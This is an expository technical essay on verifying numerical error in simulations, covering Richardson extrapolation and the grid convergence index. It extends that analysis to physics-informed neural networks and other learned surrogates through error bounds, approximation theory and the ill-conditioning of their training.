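# Numerical error in learned models and what can stand in for solution verification

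## Solution verification and why a trained network has no grid to refine

Solution verification means estimating the numerical error in a particular computed solution when the exact solution is unknown. It comes from computational simulation, in which engineers describe a flow, a temperature field or a loaded structure with partial differential equations and solve them approximately by computer. The computer usually divides the domain into a grid of small cells, replaces the equations with algebraic relations between neighbouring cells, and solves those. Because the answer depends somewhat on the grid, engineers can refine the grid, solve again, and use the change in the answer to estimate how far it still is from the exact one. Neural networks now do some of the work of such simulations, but a trained network has no grid that can be refined to estimate its error.

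In *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, Roy treats verification as the mathematical question of whether a program solves the chosen equations correctly, and validation as the physical question of whether they are the right equations. Validation compares a simulation with a measurement. Engineers judge the difference between the two against the validation uncertainty, to which numerical error contributes. Without an estimate of that error, they cannot tell whether a discrepancy comes from a bad turbulence model or a coarse grid.

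Verification has two parts, code verification and solution verification. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, defines code verification as determining that the program implements the mathematical model correctly. It evaluates the error against a known reference solution. Since few realistic equations have known solutions, engineers often manufacture one. They pick a smooth function, insert it into the equations, and add the source term that makes it an exact solution. The program must then reproduce the function, with an error that shrinks under refinement at the rate theory predicts. Solution verification estimates the error of an output for the application of interest, where there is no reference solution. Code verification has to come first, since a wrong program can pass a grid study. It is mostly done once, whereas every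 significantly different simulation needs its own solution verification.

### From three grids to an error band

Roy names three main sources of numerical error. Round-off error comes from the finite number of digits a computer stores. In single precision, for example, three times one third can come out as 0.9999999. Iterative error arises because programs solve large or nonlinear systems by repeatedly improving an approximate solution, and stop before the improvement is complete. Discretization error is the difference between the exact solution of the equations and the exact solution of their version on a finite grid. It is generally the largest of the three and the one a grid study targets. When an engineer measures how fast discretization error falls, Roy asks for each of the other two to be at least 100 times smaller so that they don't disturb the result.

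The method goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson, who used it around 1910 for the stresses in a masonry dam, calculating by hand. Write $f_h$ for the computed quantity on a grid of spacing $h$. If the solution is smooth and the grid fine enough, then

$$f_h = f_{\text{exact}} + g\,h^p + \text{higher-order terms},$$

where $g$ is a constant and $p$ is the order of convergence. For a second-order method ($p=2$), halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter. Drop the higher-order terms and three unknowns remain, $f_{\text{exact}}$, $g$ and $p$, so solutions on three grids determine them. With $f_1$ on the fine grid, $f_2$ on the medium, $f_3$ on the coarse, and a constant refinement ratio $r$ between them,

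$$p = \frac{\ln\left[(f_3-f_2)/(f_2-f_1)\right]}{\ln r}, \qquad f_{\text{exact}} \approx f_1 + \frac{f_1-f_2}{r^p-1}.$$

The first formula gives the observed order of convergence, which is the power of the spacing at which the error falls. The second is Richardson extrapolation.

Suppose three grids, each twice as fine as the last, give 1.080, 1.040 and 1.020 for some quantity. The value changes by 0.040 at the first refinement and by 0.020 at the second. The ratio of these changes and the refinement ratio are both 2, so the observed order is $\ln 2/\ln 2 = 1$. The extrapolated value is $1.020 + (1.020-1.040)/(2-1) = 1.000$, so the estimated error of the fine-grid solution is 0.020.

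An estimate of this kind can miss on either side. Roy reckons that the true error has an equal chance of being larger or smaller, so a band exactly as wide as the estimate deserves only 50% confidence. The grid convergence index (GCI) widens it by a safety factor $F_s$:

$$\text{GCI} = F_s\,\frac{|f_2-f_1|}{r^p-1}.$$

Engineers commonly divide this by $f_1$ and quote a percentage. Patrick Roache proposed the index in *Perspective*, a 1994 paper on the uniform reporting of grid refinement studies. He recommends a factor of 1.25 when three grids are available and the observed order matches the theoretical one. In the example, the band is $1.25 \times 0.020/(2-1) = 0.025$, or about 2.5% of the fine-grid value, so the result is 1.020 ± 0.025.

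An engineer with only two grids must assume an order, and Roache recommends a safety factor of 3 for that case. In the same example, someone who had only the 1.040 and the 1.020 and assumed a second-order method would divide the difference between them by $2^2-1=3$. With a safety factor of 1.25, they would report a band of about 0.008 around 1.020, which falls well short of 1.000. A safety factor of 3 widens the band to 0.020, which just reaches 1.000.

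The division by $r^p-1$ matters because people do report the plain difference between two grids as if it were the error. Roy shows that a 5% difference can mean an error of 0.71% for a third-order method with doubled grids, but 9.1% for a first-order method with a refinement ratio of 1.5. Roache (2008), in *Comments on the Third Lisbon V&V Workshop*, gives an extreme case in which a first-order method is run on grids of 100 and 99 cells per side, and the plain difference understates the error by a factor of 99.

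### The asymptotic range

All of this assumes that the higher-order terms are negligible. That holds in the asymptotic range, the range of grid spacings where the leading term $g\,h^p$ dominates and the error therefore falls as a fixed power of $h$. Outside this range, the three equations still have a solution, but the resulting $p$ and $f_{\text{exact}}$ may be meaningless.

Richardson extrapolation is accurate only in the asymptotic range, according to Phillips and Roy (2014), and that range can be hard to reach. Lockard, of NASA, recalls Oberkampf and Blottner observing that for the steady Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of viscous flow, the grid often has to be fine enough to reduce the error to about 0.1% before the expected order appears. Many engineers would not need the error to be that small. Shock waves add to the difficulty because the error expansion behind the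 method assumes a smooth solution.

It is also hard to confirm that the solutions are in the asymptotic range. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial hosted by NASA, uses the pressure recovery of a supersonic inlet as its example. Three grids, from coarsest to finest, give 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. These values yield an observed order $p$ of 1.786, an extrapolated value of 0.97130 and a fine-grid GCI of 0.103%. The tutorial then compares the medium-grid GCI with $r^p$ times the fine-grid GCI, where $r$ is the grid refinement ratio. It finds a ratio of 1.002 and concludes that the solutions are well within the asymptotic range. But if $p$ is calculated from the same three solutions, this ratio reduces algebraically to $f_1/f_2$, the fine-grid value divided by the medium-grid value, so it is close to one whenever those two values are close. The comparison of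 the observed order of 1.786 with the theoretical order of 2 is better evidence.

A suspiciously high observed order can also make the uncertainty band too narrow. *XRePIT* (2025), which couples a neural network to a conventional flow solver, includes a grid study of a heat-transfer coefficient (the Nusselt number) with values of 45.976, 55.366 and 57.497. The observed order is 5.34 and the fine-grid GCI is 0.52%. Solvers of this type are commonly second-order. With an order of 2 and the refinement ratio of about 1.54 that the published figures imply, the GCI would be roughly 3.4%.

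Specialists disagree about how much this undermines the GCI. Roy holds that far outside the asymptotic range the extrapolation may behave at random, so no safety factor is sure to be conservative. Roache accepts this for the error estimate but not for the uncertainty band. He reports that the GCI has enclosed the true error in roughly 95% of hundreds of cases, including many outside the asymptotic range and some in which the solutions did not change monotonically. The two claims are compatible because Roy is talking about a guarantee for the case at hand, while Roache is describing a success rate over a population of flow problems, which can be high without guaranteeing any single result. Roache thinks it takes on the order of 100 cases to make a claim of 95% credible.

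The profession has accepted the grid convergence index (GCI) on its track record. The *Journal of Fluids Engineering*'s *Editorial Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy* says the journal will not consider numerical solutions of fluids problems unless authors address systematic error testing. The recommended procedure calls for three grids, preferably with a refinement ratio above 1.3, and an iteration error at least ten times smaller than the discretization error. Authors who use the GCI need not defend the method to reviewers. In the journal's own example, the local order of accuracy ranges from 0.012 to 8.47 across one velocity profile, and the solutions oscillate from grid to grid at a fifth of the points. The procedure still averages the order over the profile and draws error bars.

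### Four kinds of learned model

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them to reduce a measure of misfit called the loss. Four kinds of network stand in for simulations or experiments:

- A physics-informed neural network (PINN) learns to satisfy a differential equation, with its boundary and initial conditions, at sampled points of the domain.
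- A neural operator learns to map an input function, such as a forcing field, to the corresponding solution function, so that one trained network serves a whole family of problems.
- A data-driven surrogate learns to reproduce the outputs of a simulation or an experiment from examples of inputs and outputs.
- A world model learns to predict the next state of an environment from its present state and an action.

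The categories overlap, and many neural operators are also data-driven surrogates. Training involves chance in all four. The training seed is the number that initializes the random number generator, and it determines things like the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks, which will generally give different answers to the same question.

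Evaluating a PINN on a finer set of points samples the same function more densely and leaves its error unchanged. Refining the simulation that supplied a surrogate's training data improves the data but does not show how well the network learned them. A larger network, more data or longer training may each reduce the error, but there is no general guarantee that the error of the network training actually produces will fall as a fixed power of any of these quantities. A larger network also requires a new training run with new starting values, so the change in its answer combines the effects of size and chance. In a grid study, by contrast, rerunning the same program on the same grid gives the same answer apart from round-off, provided the solution is properly converged.

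Two current papers apply grid-refinement methods to their conventional solvers but not to their networks. *Solving BDNK diffusion using physics-informed neural networks* (2026), a study in relativistic hydrodynamics, applies Richardson's method to its conventional simulations by comparing runs with N, 2N and 4N cells. A PINN has no such cell count to double. *XRePIT* likewise applies the GCI to its conventional solver and compares the errors of its network architectures separately.

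The time step of a network that advances a solution through time resembles a grid spacing. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) tests whether Richardson's method can make use of it, on a learned simulator of two-dimensional frictionless gas flow. The test scores how well an error signal picks out the cells where the simulator is wrong, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. At the shortest prediction horizon, 2, Richardson's method scores about 0.88, slightly ahead of the 0.86 for step doubling, a related check that compares a long step with shorter ones over the same interval. From a horizon of 4 onward, Richardson's method drops to chance, while step doubling scores between 0.81 and 0.97 at all horizons. The paper attributes the drop to the simulator's failures no longer being mainly truncation error, which comes from taking finite steps and is the only kind of error Richardson's formula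 accounts for. Comparing a network with itself can therefore still help an engineer find where to distrust the simulator, but these scores measure only ranking and don't provide an error band in the units of the solution.

### A test-set score in place of an error estimate

The usual substitute is to measure the finished network's average error on a test set, which consists of examples held back from training. In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, John Jakeman, Lorena Barba, Joaquim Martins and Thomas O'Leary-Roseberry (2025) observe that solution verification of learned models now amounts to such a score, which they call insufficient. They come from the engineering tradition described above, and they ask how much of its discipline applies to machine learning used to learn or speed up simulations of physical systems.

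Their argument depends on where a trained model's error comes from. Training uses finitely many examples (sampling error), it stops before finding the best parameters (optimization error), and the result depends on the random seed. A single score for a single network combines these effects with the limits of the architecture. If the score is 3%, nobody can tell from it whether more data or longer training would help, or whether another seed would have given 2% or 5%. In a grid study, the engineer at least knows which error they are examining and what should reduce it.

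The test score averages error over inputs whose answers are already known, while solution verification concerns a single output whose answer is unknown. A model with an average error of 3% can still have an error of 30% on the one input that matters, especially if that input is unlike the test examples. If the reference answers come from a simulation, the score measures the model's distance from that simulation, which has its own discretization error.

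Jakeman and colleagues make sixteen recommendations in the journal *Machine Learning: Science and Technology*, as GW Engineering's *New Research Outlines Recommendations for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2026) reports. Three of them bear on numerical error. Recommendation 5, the counterpart of code verification, is to verify the code implementation with idealized test problems, by training the model on a problem with a known solution and checking whether it reproduces that solution. Recommendation 6 is to verify solution accuracy with realistic benchmarks, which are closer to the intended use. Recommendation 12 is to quantify the model's sensitivities, or how much its predictions change when the choices behind it change.

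These recommendations are sensible, but they leave the gap open. *Enabling Real-Time Training of a Wildfire-to-Smoke Map with Multilinear Operators* (2026) treats them as a checklist, ticking recommendation 6 and citing four of its own figures and one other publication. That is a fair way to meet the recommendation as worded. However, a benchmark comes with a reference answer, which a forecast of tomorrow's smoke does not yet have. Under ASME's definitions, evaluating an error against a reference is code verification rather than solution verification.

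Recommendation 12 is closer to a grid study, since it involves changing something and observing how the prediction changes. For grid studies, Roache objected that the plain difference between solutions on two grids can be made almost as small as one likes without improving the solution, and that only dividing it by $r^p-1$ turns it into an estimate of the distance to the exact answer. Recommendation 12 lacks such a divisor, because no one has a general formula for it when the change is to the seed, the network size or the training data.

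## Approximation, sampling and optimization error

A trained network has approximation error, the error of the best model its architecture can represent, as well as sampling error and optimization error. A short calculation bounds the total error in terms of these three. The bound takes the place of the error formula used in a grid study, but it contains no quantity like grid spacing raised to a known power.

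### The bound for a physics-informed network

A PINN approximates the unknown solution $u$ of an equation by a network $u_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$. Putting $u_\theta$ into the equation leaves a remainder, the residual. Let $L(\theta)$ be the root-mean-square residual over the whole domain, including the mismatch in the boundary and initial conditions. Let $\hat L(\theta)$ be the same quantity computed only at the collocation points, the sampled points where training evaluates the equation. Training minimizes $\hat L$, although the engineer wants $L$ to be small.

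*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), from a doctoral course in Bolzano, define the three parts in this way, with $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that training actually returns:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{app}} = \min_\theta L(\theta), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{samp}} = \max_\theta |L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta)|, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{opt}} = \hat L(\hat\theta) - \min_\theta \hat L(\theta).$$

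Now let $\theta^*$ be the parameters with the smallest $L$, so that $L(\theta^*)=\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives an identity:

$$L(\hat\theta) = L(\theta^*) + \big[L(\hat\theta)-\hat L(\hat\theta)\big] + \big[\hat L(\hat\theta)-\hat L(\theta^*)\big] + \big[\hat L(\theta^*)-L(\theta^*)\big].$$

Two of the brackets compare $L$ with $\hat L$ for one and the same network, so neither can exceed $\varepsilon_{\text{samp}}$. The middle bracket cannot exceed $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, because $\hat L(\theta^*)$ is at least as large as the lowest possible training loss. Hence

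$$L(\hat\theta) \le \varepsilon_{\text{app}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{samp}} + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}}.$$

Suppose the best network has a loss of 0.001, the two versions of the loss never differ by more than 0.002, and training stops with the training loss 0.010 above its minimum. The trained network's loss over the whole domain is then at most 0.001 + 2 × 0.002 + 0.010 = 0.015.

This is still a bound on the residual. To bound the solution error, De Ryck and Mishra (2024), in *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models*, assume that the equation satisfies $\|u-u_\theta\| \le C\,L(\theta)^\alpha$, where $C$ is the stability constant and $\alpha > 0$. The total error is then at most $C(\varepsilon_{\text{app}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{samp}}+\varepsilon_{\text{opt}})^\alpha$. They also measure optimization error against the training loss of some good network instead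 of the lowest possible loss, which nobody knows. Their version can be negative, but an engineer who has a good network can compute it.

### The bound for a surrogate trained on data

For a data-driven surrogate, let $f(z)$ be the simulation's output for an input $z$, and suppose the inputs follow some probability distribution. $L(\theta)$ is now the root-mean-square difference between the surrogate and $f$ over that distribution, and $\hat L(\theta)$ is the same difference over the training examples. The same derivation applies, but it needs no stability constant because $L$ already measures the surrogate's distance from $f$.

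The target, however, is only a simulation. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|u-u_{\hat\theta}\| \le \|u-f\| + \varepsilon_{\text{app}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{samp}} + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}},$$

where the added term is the simulation's own numerical error, which a grid study can estimate. The same bound covers a neural operator trained on examples, with a function as the input $z$. It also covers a single step of a world model, with a state and an action as the input and the next state as the target.

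A PINN's user chooses the collocation points and can add more with some extra computing. The Bolzano lecture notes therefore treat the PINN's sampling error as quadrature error, the error of replacing an integral with a finite sum. A surrogate's user must run another simulation for each new example. The bound also assumes that future inputs follow the same distribution as the training examples, and if they don't, none of its terms covers the difference.

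### How large sampling error can be

A learned solution can have zero training loss and still have a large error. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the equation $f(x)=0$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. It constructs functions that equal zero at equally spaced collocation points and rise to 1 between them. With ten intervals, the training loss is zero but the average error is at least 0.98. Adding points doesn't help, because the functions can become steeper as the points move closer together.

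A guarantee therefore has to limit how wild the networks can be. De Ryck and Mishra (2021), in *Error analysis for physics informed neural networks (PINNs) approximating Kolmogorov PDEs*, prove one that applies to PINN residuals and to plain data fitting alike. They assume $k$ parameters, each between $-a$ and $a$, a squared loss that never exceeds $c$, and a limit $\Lambda$ on how fast the squared loss changes with the parameters. For the network that minimizes the training loss, $L \le \hat L + \epsilon$ then holds with probability at least $1-\eta$ if the number $M$ of random points satisfies

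$$M \ge \frac{c^2}{2\epsilon^4}\left(k\ln\frac{2a\Lambda}{\epsilon^2}+\ln\frac{1}{\eta}\right).$$

For a modest network of 10,000 parameters, with $a$, $c$ and $\Lambda$ set to 1, the formula gives about 5 trillion training points for $\epsilon = 0.01$ with 95% confidence. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies that number by about 18. Nobody trains a PINN on so many points, and many PINNs work well without them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It has to cover every network in the class, including ones that training would never produce, so it is useless for estimating the error in one trained network.

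### Where the comparison with grid errors fails

Approximation error resembles discretization error, since both come from describing a continuous function with finitely many numbers. Optimization error resembles iterative error, since both come from stopping an algorithm early. Sampling error has no exact counterpart among the three classical sources, because choosing a grid usually determines both how the program represents the solution and where it imposes the equations. A PINN's user makes these two choices separately. Round-off error also occurs in PINNs, but the bound doesn't include it.

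Approximation error resembles discretization error, but it is harder to observe separately. Discretization error is the error in the exact solution of the grid equations. A good solver comes very close to that solution, so an engineer can watch the error fall while refining the grid. Approximation error is the error of the best network in the class, which nobody has. An engineer who enlarges a network therefore sees only the combined approximation, sampling and optimization error.

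Iterative error is also much easier to control. A well-behaved solver can reduce it as far below discretization error as Roy requires if it runs long enough. Jakeman and colleagues point out that models that are linear in their parameters, such as polynomials, have no optimization error beyond machine precision. But a network's loss surface has local minima and flat regions, so training can stop without any indication of how much lower the loss could go.

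The three errors also interact. A larger network can lower the approximation error but make training harder, and the Bolzano lecture notes warn that better sampling can also make training harder. Grid refinement has a milder version of this problem, since finer grids often need more iterations, but the engineer can usually run the extra iterations and remove the effect.

### What theory gives for approximation error

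Approximation error is the part with the most theory, and some of the results look very much like an order of convergence. De Ryck, Lanthaler and Mishra (2021), in *On the approximation of functions by tanh neural networks*, study networks whose neurons apply the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function common in PINNs. Let $f$ be a function of $d$ variables on the unit cube with continuous derivatives up to order $s$. For every whole number $N$ above $3d/2$ there exists a network $f_N$ with two hidden layers such that, everywhere in the cube,

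$$|f - f_N| \le (1+\delta)\,\frac{1}{s!}\left(\frac{3d}{2}\right)^{s}\frac{|f|_s}{N^s}.$$

Here $|f|_s$ is the largest absolute value of any derivative of order $s$, and $\delta$ is an arbitrarily small positive number. One hidden layer's width grows in proportion to $N$ and the other's in proportion to $N^d$.

For a function of two variables with $s=4$ and $N=10$, the two layers need at most 78 and 6,000 neurons, respectively. The error is at most about 0.00034 times the largest fourth derivative. Doubling $N$ divides this bound by 16 and roughly quadruples the number of neurons in the wider layer.

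A PINN needs accurate derivatives as well, because the residual contains them. If a network stays close to a function but oscillates around it, its derivatives are wrong and its residual is large. De Ryck and colleagues show that each order of derivative lowers the convergence rate by one power of $N$, apart from logarithmic factors. For an equation with second derivatives, the rate is therefore about $N^{-(s-2)}$.

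The number of variables $d$ matters even more. To reach an error $\epsilon$, the wide layer must grow like $\epsilon^{-d/s}$. With $s=4$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, that factor is 10 for two variables and 10 billion for twenty. In a 2021 paper, De Ryck and Mishra avoid this growth for some Kolmogorov equations, a family of linear equations that includes the heat equation and the Black–Scholes equation for option prices. They write the solution as an average over random paths and construct a network that computes the average over a finite sample of paths. If the equation has constant coefficients and networks can approximate the initial data efficiently, the number of neurons grows only as a power of the dimension. However, the bound on the number of neurons also grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$, with an exponent above 13, so halving the error multiplies the bound by more than 8,000.

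De Ryck and Mishra's review gives a bound for Navier–Stokes flow in a periodic box. If the initial velocity is smooth enough, there are tanh networks whose residual in the momentum equation falls like $N^{-(k-2)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $k$ measures the smoothness of the flow. The bound holds only over a time interval on which the smooth solution exists.

A Fourier neural operator breaks its input function into waves and learns how to transform the lower frequencies. *On universal approximation and error bounds for Fourier Neural Operators* (Kovachki, Lanthaler and Mishra, 2021) proves that such operators can approximate any continuous operator. It also shows that, for a model of flow through porous rock and for Navier–Stokes, the required size grows at most roughly in proportion to the reciprocal of the error. DeepONets combine learned building blocks instead of fixed waves. In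 one of the paper's estimates, replacing the waves with learned approximations can multiply the worst mismatch by $(2N+1)^d$ times the size of the output, where $N$ here is the highest frequency kept and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With $N=8$ in two dimensions, $(2N+1)^d$ is 289.

### Good weights exist, but training has to find them

These results all prove that suitable parameters exist, usually by constructing them. De Ryck and colleagues cut the unit cube into $N^d$ small cubes of side $1/N$ and approximate the function on each by a polynomial. They then build tanh networks that approximate the polynomials and switch each one on in its own cube. The rate $N^{-s}$ is thus the rate of a grid method, because the construction builds a grid into the network. Training starts from random parameters and follows the slope of the loss, and nothing directs it towards this construction. In their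 2021 paper, De Ryck and Mishra say it is unclear whether gradient descent reaches a global minimum.

The approximation and sampling theorems are both correct, but together they give no guarantee for the constructed networks with a practical number of sample points. For two variables and $s=3$, the approximation theorem allows weights that grow like $N^{11}$. The number of points required by the tanh version of the sampling theorem grows with the fourth power of the largest allowed weight, so doubling $N$ multiplies that number by up to $2^{44}$, or about 18 trillion, through the weights alone.

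Better proofs can't remove the difficulty entirely. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, Philipp Grohs and Felix Voigtlaender (2021) study functions that networks can approximate at a fast rate. They show that no algorithm, deterministic or randomized, can in general recover these functions from point samples at the same rate. This limit applies to gradient descent too. The reason is similar to the example of Mukherjee and colleagues. A small network can produce a narrow spike, and an algorithm that has no sample inside the spike cannot distinguish the function from zero.

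*The gap between theory and practice in function approximation with deep neural networks* (Ben Adcock and Nick Dexter, 2021) reports experiments in which trained networks were less accurate than approximation theory shows is possible. Adcock and Dexter trained networks of various widths and depths on smooth and piecewise smooth functions and compared them with compressed sensing, a method that recovers a function's expansion from relatively few samples. The networks did relatively poorly on smooth functions, for which the theoretical guarantees are strongest, and better on some of the piecewise smooth ones. Adcock and Dexter also prove that a particular architecture and training procedure can match compressed sensing. The gap can therefore be closed for some classes of functions, but closing it this way gives no more accuracy than compressed sensing.

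### Separating the parts on a problem with a known solution

An engineer can measure much of this on a manufactured problem, where the exact solution is known. The identity behind the bound holds for any reference network, so the engineer can use an available network in place of the unknown best one.

To get that reference, the engineer trains the same architecture directly on the known solution, preferably on its derivatives as well as its values. The next step is to evaluate the PINN loss of both networks, first at the original collocation points and then at a dense set of fresh points. Suppose the losses are:

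| Network | Collocation points | Dense fresh points |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted directly to the solution | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Trained as a PINN | 0.010 | 0.013 |

The PINN's loss on the dense points then splits into 0.002 from the reference network's loss, 0.003 from the PINN's sampling gap and 0.008 from the difference in training loss between the two networks. These three terms account for the whole loss because the reference network has no sampling gap.

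The direct fit gives an upper limit on approximation error, because a loss of 0.002 proves that the architecture can do at least that well. Had the fit ended at 0.012, the engineer could not tell whether the network was too small or the fit had gone badly, since fitting has its own optimization error. The 0.008 difference in training loss is firmer evidence. It proves that the same architecture has parameters with a much lower training loss than the PINN reached, so the PINN's optimization error is at least 0.008. If the fitted network had the higher training loss, the comparison would not show how far the PINN was from its minimum.

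Testing a trained network at fresh points measures the sampling gap for that network, which may be far smaller than the maximum over all networks in the bound. Fresh points can still miss a narrow spike, and they don't show how the choice of collocation points affected the trained network. To assess that effect, Jakeman and colleagues recommend retraining on different samples of the data. The resulting variation combines the effects of sampling and optimization, because changing the data also changes the optimizer's path.

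Comparing optimizers means training the same network on the same points from the same starting values. The Bolzano lecture notes describe a common pairing of Adam, which makes fast progress early, with L-BFGS, which uses curvature and often does better late in training. If Adam stops at a loss of 0.010 and L-BFGS reaches 0.004, Adam's run has an optimization error of at least 0.006. If both stop at 0.010, they may have found the minimum or got stuck at similar losses above it.

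Jakeman and colleagues suggest another test, which removes approximation error by generating the training data from a randomly chosen instance of the model itself. The architecture can then represent the answer exactly, so any remaining error comes from sampling and optimization. An engineer can test a PINN the same way by using a random network as the manufactured solution. That network may be smoother than the solution of the real problem, so the test can underestimate the error on the real problem.

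Only the direct fit and the random-network test need a known solution. On the real problem, a PINN's user can still evaluate the loss at new points and try another optimizer. Evaluating a surrogate's loss at new points requires new simulation runs. According to the lecture notes, optimization rather than network capacity is the limiting factor on many standard PINN benchmarks.

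## Why PINN training stops short of the accuracy the network could reach

If optimization error makes up most of a PINN's error, training the same network better should reduce the error sharply. Researchers have run versions of this test since 2021, mostly on equations with known solutions. The results support the claim on most standard benchmark problems, though fluid flow is a partial exception.

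### Networks that fail on easy equations

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, trained PINNs on the convection equation,

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+\beta\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}=0,$$

which carries an initial profile along at speed $\beta$ without changing its shape. They started from a sine wave on a periodic domain, so the solution is simply $\sin(x-\beta t)$. The network had four layers of 50 neurons. They trained it with L-BFGS, tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 2, and averaged the errors over at least ten seeds. The PINN did well for small $\beta$, but above $\beta=10$ its relative error reached almost 100%, which is what a network would score by answering zero everywhere. On a reaction–diffusion equation, which combines local growth with spreading, the error was 93% when both coefficients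 were 5.

The failed convection networks reproduced the wave only at early times. Part of the reason is that any constant function satisfies both the equation and the periodic boundary condition exactly, and only the initial condition rules it out. A network can therefore make much of its loss small with a solution that is wrong over most of the domain.

Krishnapriyan and colleagues tried two remedies. In curriculum training, the network first learns the equation with a small coefficient, which then rises in stages to the intended value. In the other, the network learns short time segments one after another. Both left the architecture unchanged and cut the error by up to one or two orders of magnitude. The curriculum result is better evidence about the network's capacity because the network ends up solving the original problem over the whole domain, whereas a short time segment is easier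 to represent.

Giving the equation a smaller weight in the loss made the loss easier to minimize, but the resulting solutions no longer satisfied the equation.

### Ill-conditioning

The trouble comes largely from differentiation, and a problem without any neural network shows how. Take the equation $u''=f$ between 0 and $\pi$, with $u=0$ at both ends, and approximate the solution by a sum of 50 sine waves, $u(x)=\sum_k a_k\sin kx$. The parameters are the amplitudes $a_k$. Differentiating $\sin kx$ twice multiplies it by $-k^2$, so if $f_k$ is the amplitude of $\sin kx$ in $f$, the squared residual is, up to a constant factor,

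$$L(a)=\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{50}\left(k^2a_k+f_k\right)^2.$$

The second derivative of the loss with respect to $a_k$, which is its curvature in that direction, is $k^4$. It equals 1 for the first mode and 6.25 million for the fiftieth. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, and a problem is ill-conditioned when this ratio is large.

Each step of gradient descent subtracts $\eta$ times the slope of the loss from each parameter, where $\eta$ is the step size. In this example, that multiplies the error in $a_k$ by $1-\eta k^4$. The error in $a_{50}$ grows without limit if $\eta$ is above 2/6,250,000. With $\eta=1/6{,}250{,}000$, gradient descent gets $a_{50}$ exactly right in one step, but each step removes one part in 6.25 million of the error in $a_1$. Reducing that error to a tenth of its initial size takes about 14 million steps.

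This is hard to see from the loss, because an error in $a_1$ adds 6.25 million times less to it than an equal error in $a_{50}$. But $a_1$ sets the broad shape of the solution, which an engineer probably cares about most.

The change of variables $b_k=k^2a_k$ removes the problem. The loss becomes $\frac12\sum(b_k+f_k)^2$, every curvature is 1, and gradient descent can finish in a single step. This kind of rescaling is called preconditioning. De Ryck and colleagues have analysed PINN training as a problem of operator preconditioning, where a good preconditioner has to undo the uneven stretching that the differential operator causes.

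In a real network, each parameter affects many frequencies at once, so nobody can write down the rescaling by hand. The slow directions can also differ. Gradient descent tends to fit a network's high frequencies last (spectral bias), whereas in the sine example the lowest frequency comes last. But both cases have the spread of curvatures. *Challenges in Training PINNs* (Rathore, Lei and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this spread in PINN losses, shows that it hinders training, and proves a connection between ill-conditioned differential operators and ill-conditioned losses.

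Ill-conditioning also helps explain an older diagnosis from 2021, when Wang, Teng and Perdikaris attributed PINN failures to unbalanced gradients. The loss adds up terms for the equation, the boundary and the initial condition, and if one term has a much larger gradient than the others, training mostly reduces that term. Their remedy adjusts the weights of the terms during training. Many variants have followed, and the Bolzano lecture notes describe seven weighting schemes. Reweighting can even out the scale between terms, but it can't reduce the spread within a term, and in the sine example the whole spread of 6.25 million lies within a single term. *PDE-aware Optimizer for Physics-informed Neural Networks* (Shukla, Khullar and Churiwala, 2025), a student project, distinguishes this imbalance from a second conflict, in which two gradients of similar size point in opposite directions. Reweighting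 does little to resolve that conflict either.

### How second-order methods change the step

Adam and gradient descent are first-order methods, which use only the slope of the loss. Newton's method is second-order, so it also uses the curvature. In the sine example, it divides the slope for $a_k$ by $k^4$ and reaches the solution in one step. But for a network with $n$ parameters, the curvature is an $n\times n$ matrix, the Hessian, and solving a system of that size takes time proportional to $n^3$. Practical second-order methods differ mainly in how they avoid this computation.

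BFGS infers the curvature from steps it has already taken. Let $s$ be the latest change in the parameters and $y$ the resulting change in the gradient. Along a direction with curvature $c$, $y=cs$, so comparing the two reveals $c$. BFGS keeps an estimate $H$ of the inverse Hessian and updates it by

$$H_{\text{new}}=(I-\rho s y^{\mathsf T})\,H\,(I-\rho y s^{\mathsf T})+\rho s s^{\mathsf T},\qquad \rho=\frac{1}{y^{\mathsf T}s}.$$

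The new estimate agrees with the latest measurement, because multiplying it by $y$ gives exactly $s$. The next step follows the slope multiplied by $H$.

L-BFGS saves memory by storing only the most recent pairs of $s$ and $y$, typically 5 to 20. But ten pairs can describe the curvature in at most ten directions, and the sine example has 50 different curvatures. Self-scaled BFGS and the related self-scaled Broyden methods keep the full matrix and rescale the old estimate at each update, so that errors in its overall size do less harm to later steps.

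Gauss–Newton methods exploit the fact that a PINN's loss is a sum of squares. Let $r$ be the list of residuals at the collocation points and $J$ the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters. A small step $\Delta$ changes the residuals to approximately $r+J\Delta$. The method chooses the step that makes this as small as possible, usually with a penalty $\lambda$ on long steps:

$$(J^{\mathsf T}J+\lambda I)\,\Delta=-J^{\mathsf T}r.$$

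When $\lambda$ is large, this is a short step of ordinary gradient descent, and when $\lambda$ is small, the step corrects almost fully for the uneven curvature. Natural gradient descent measures the size of a step by how much it changes the function instead of the parameters. For PINNs, the two methods take the same step if they use the same points, as Jnini and Vella (2025) explain in *Dual Natural Gradient Descent for Scalable Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*.

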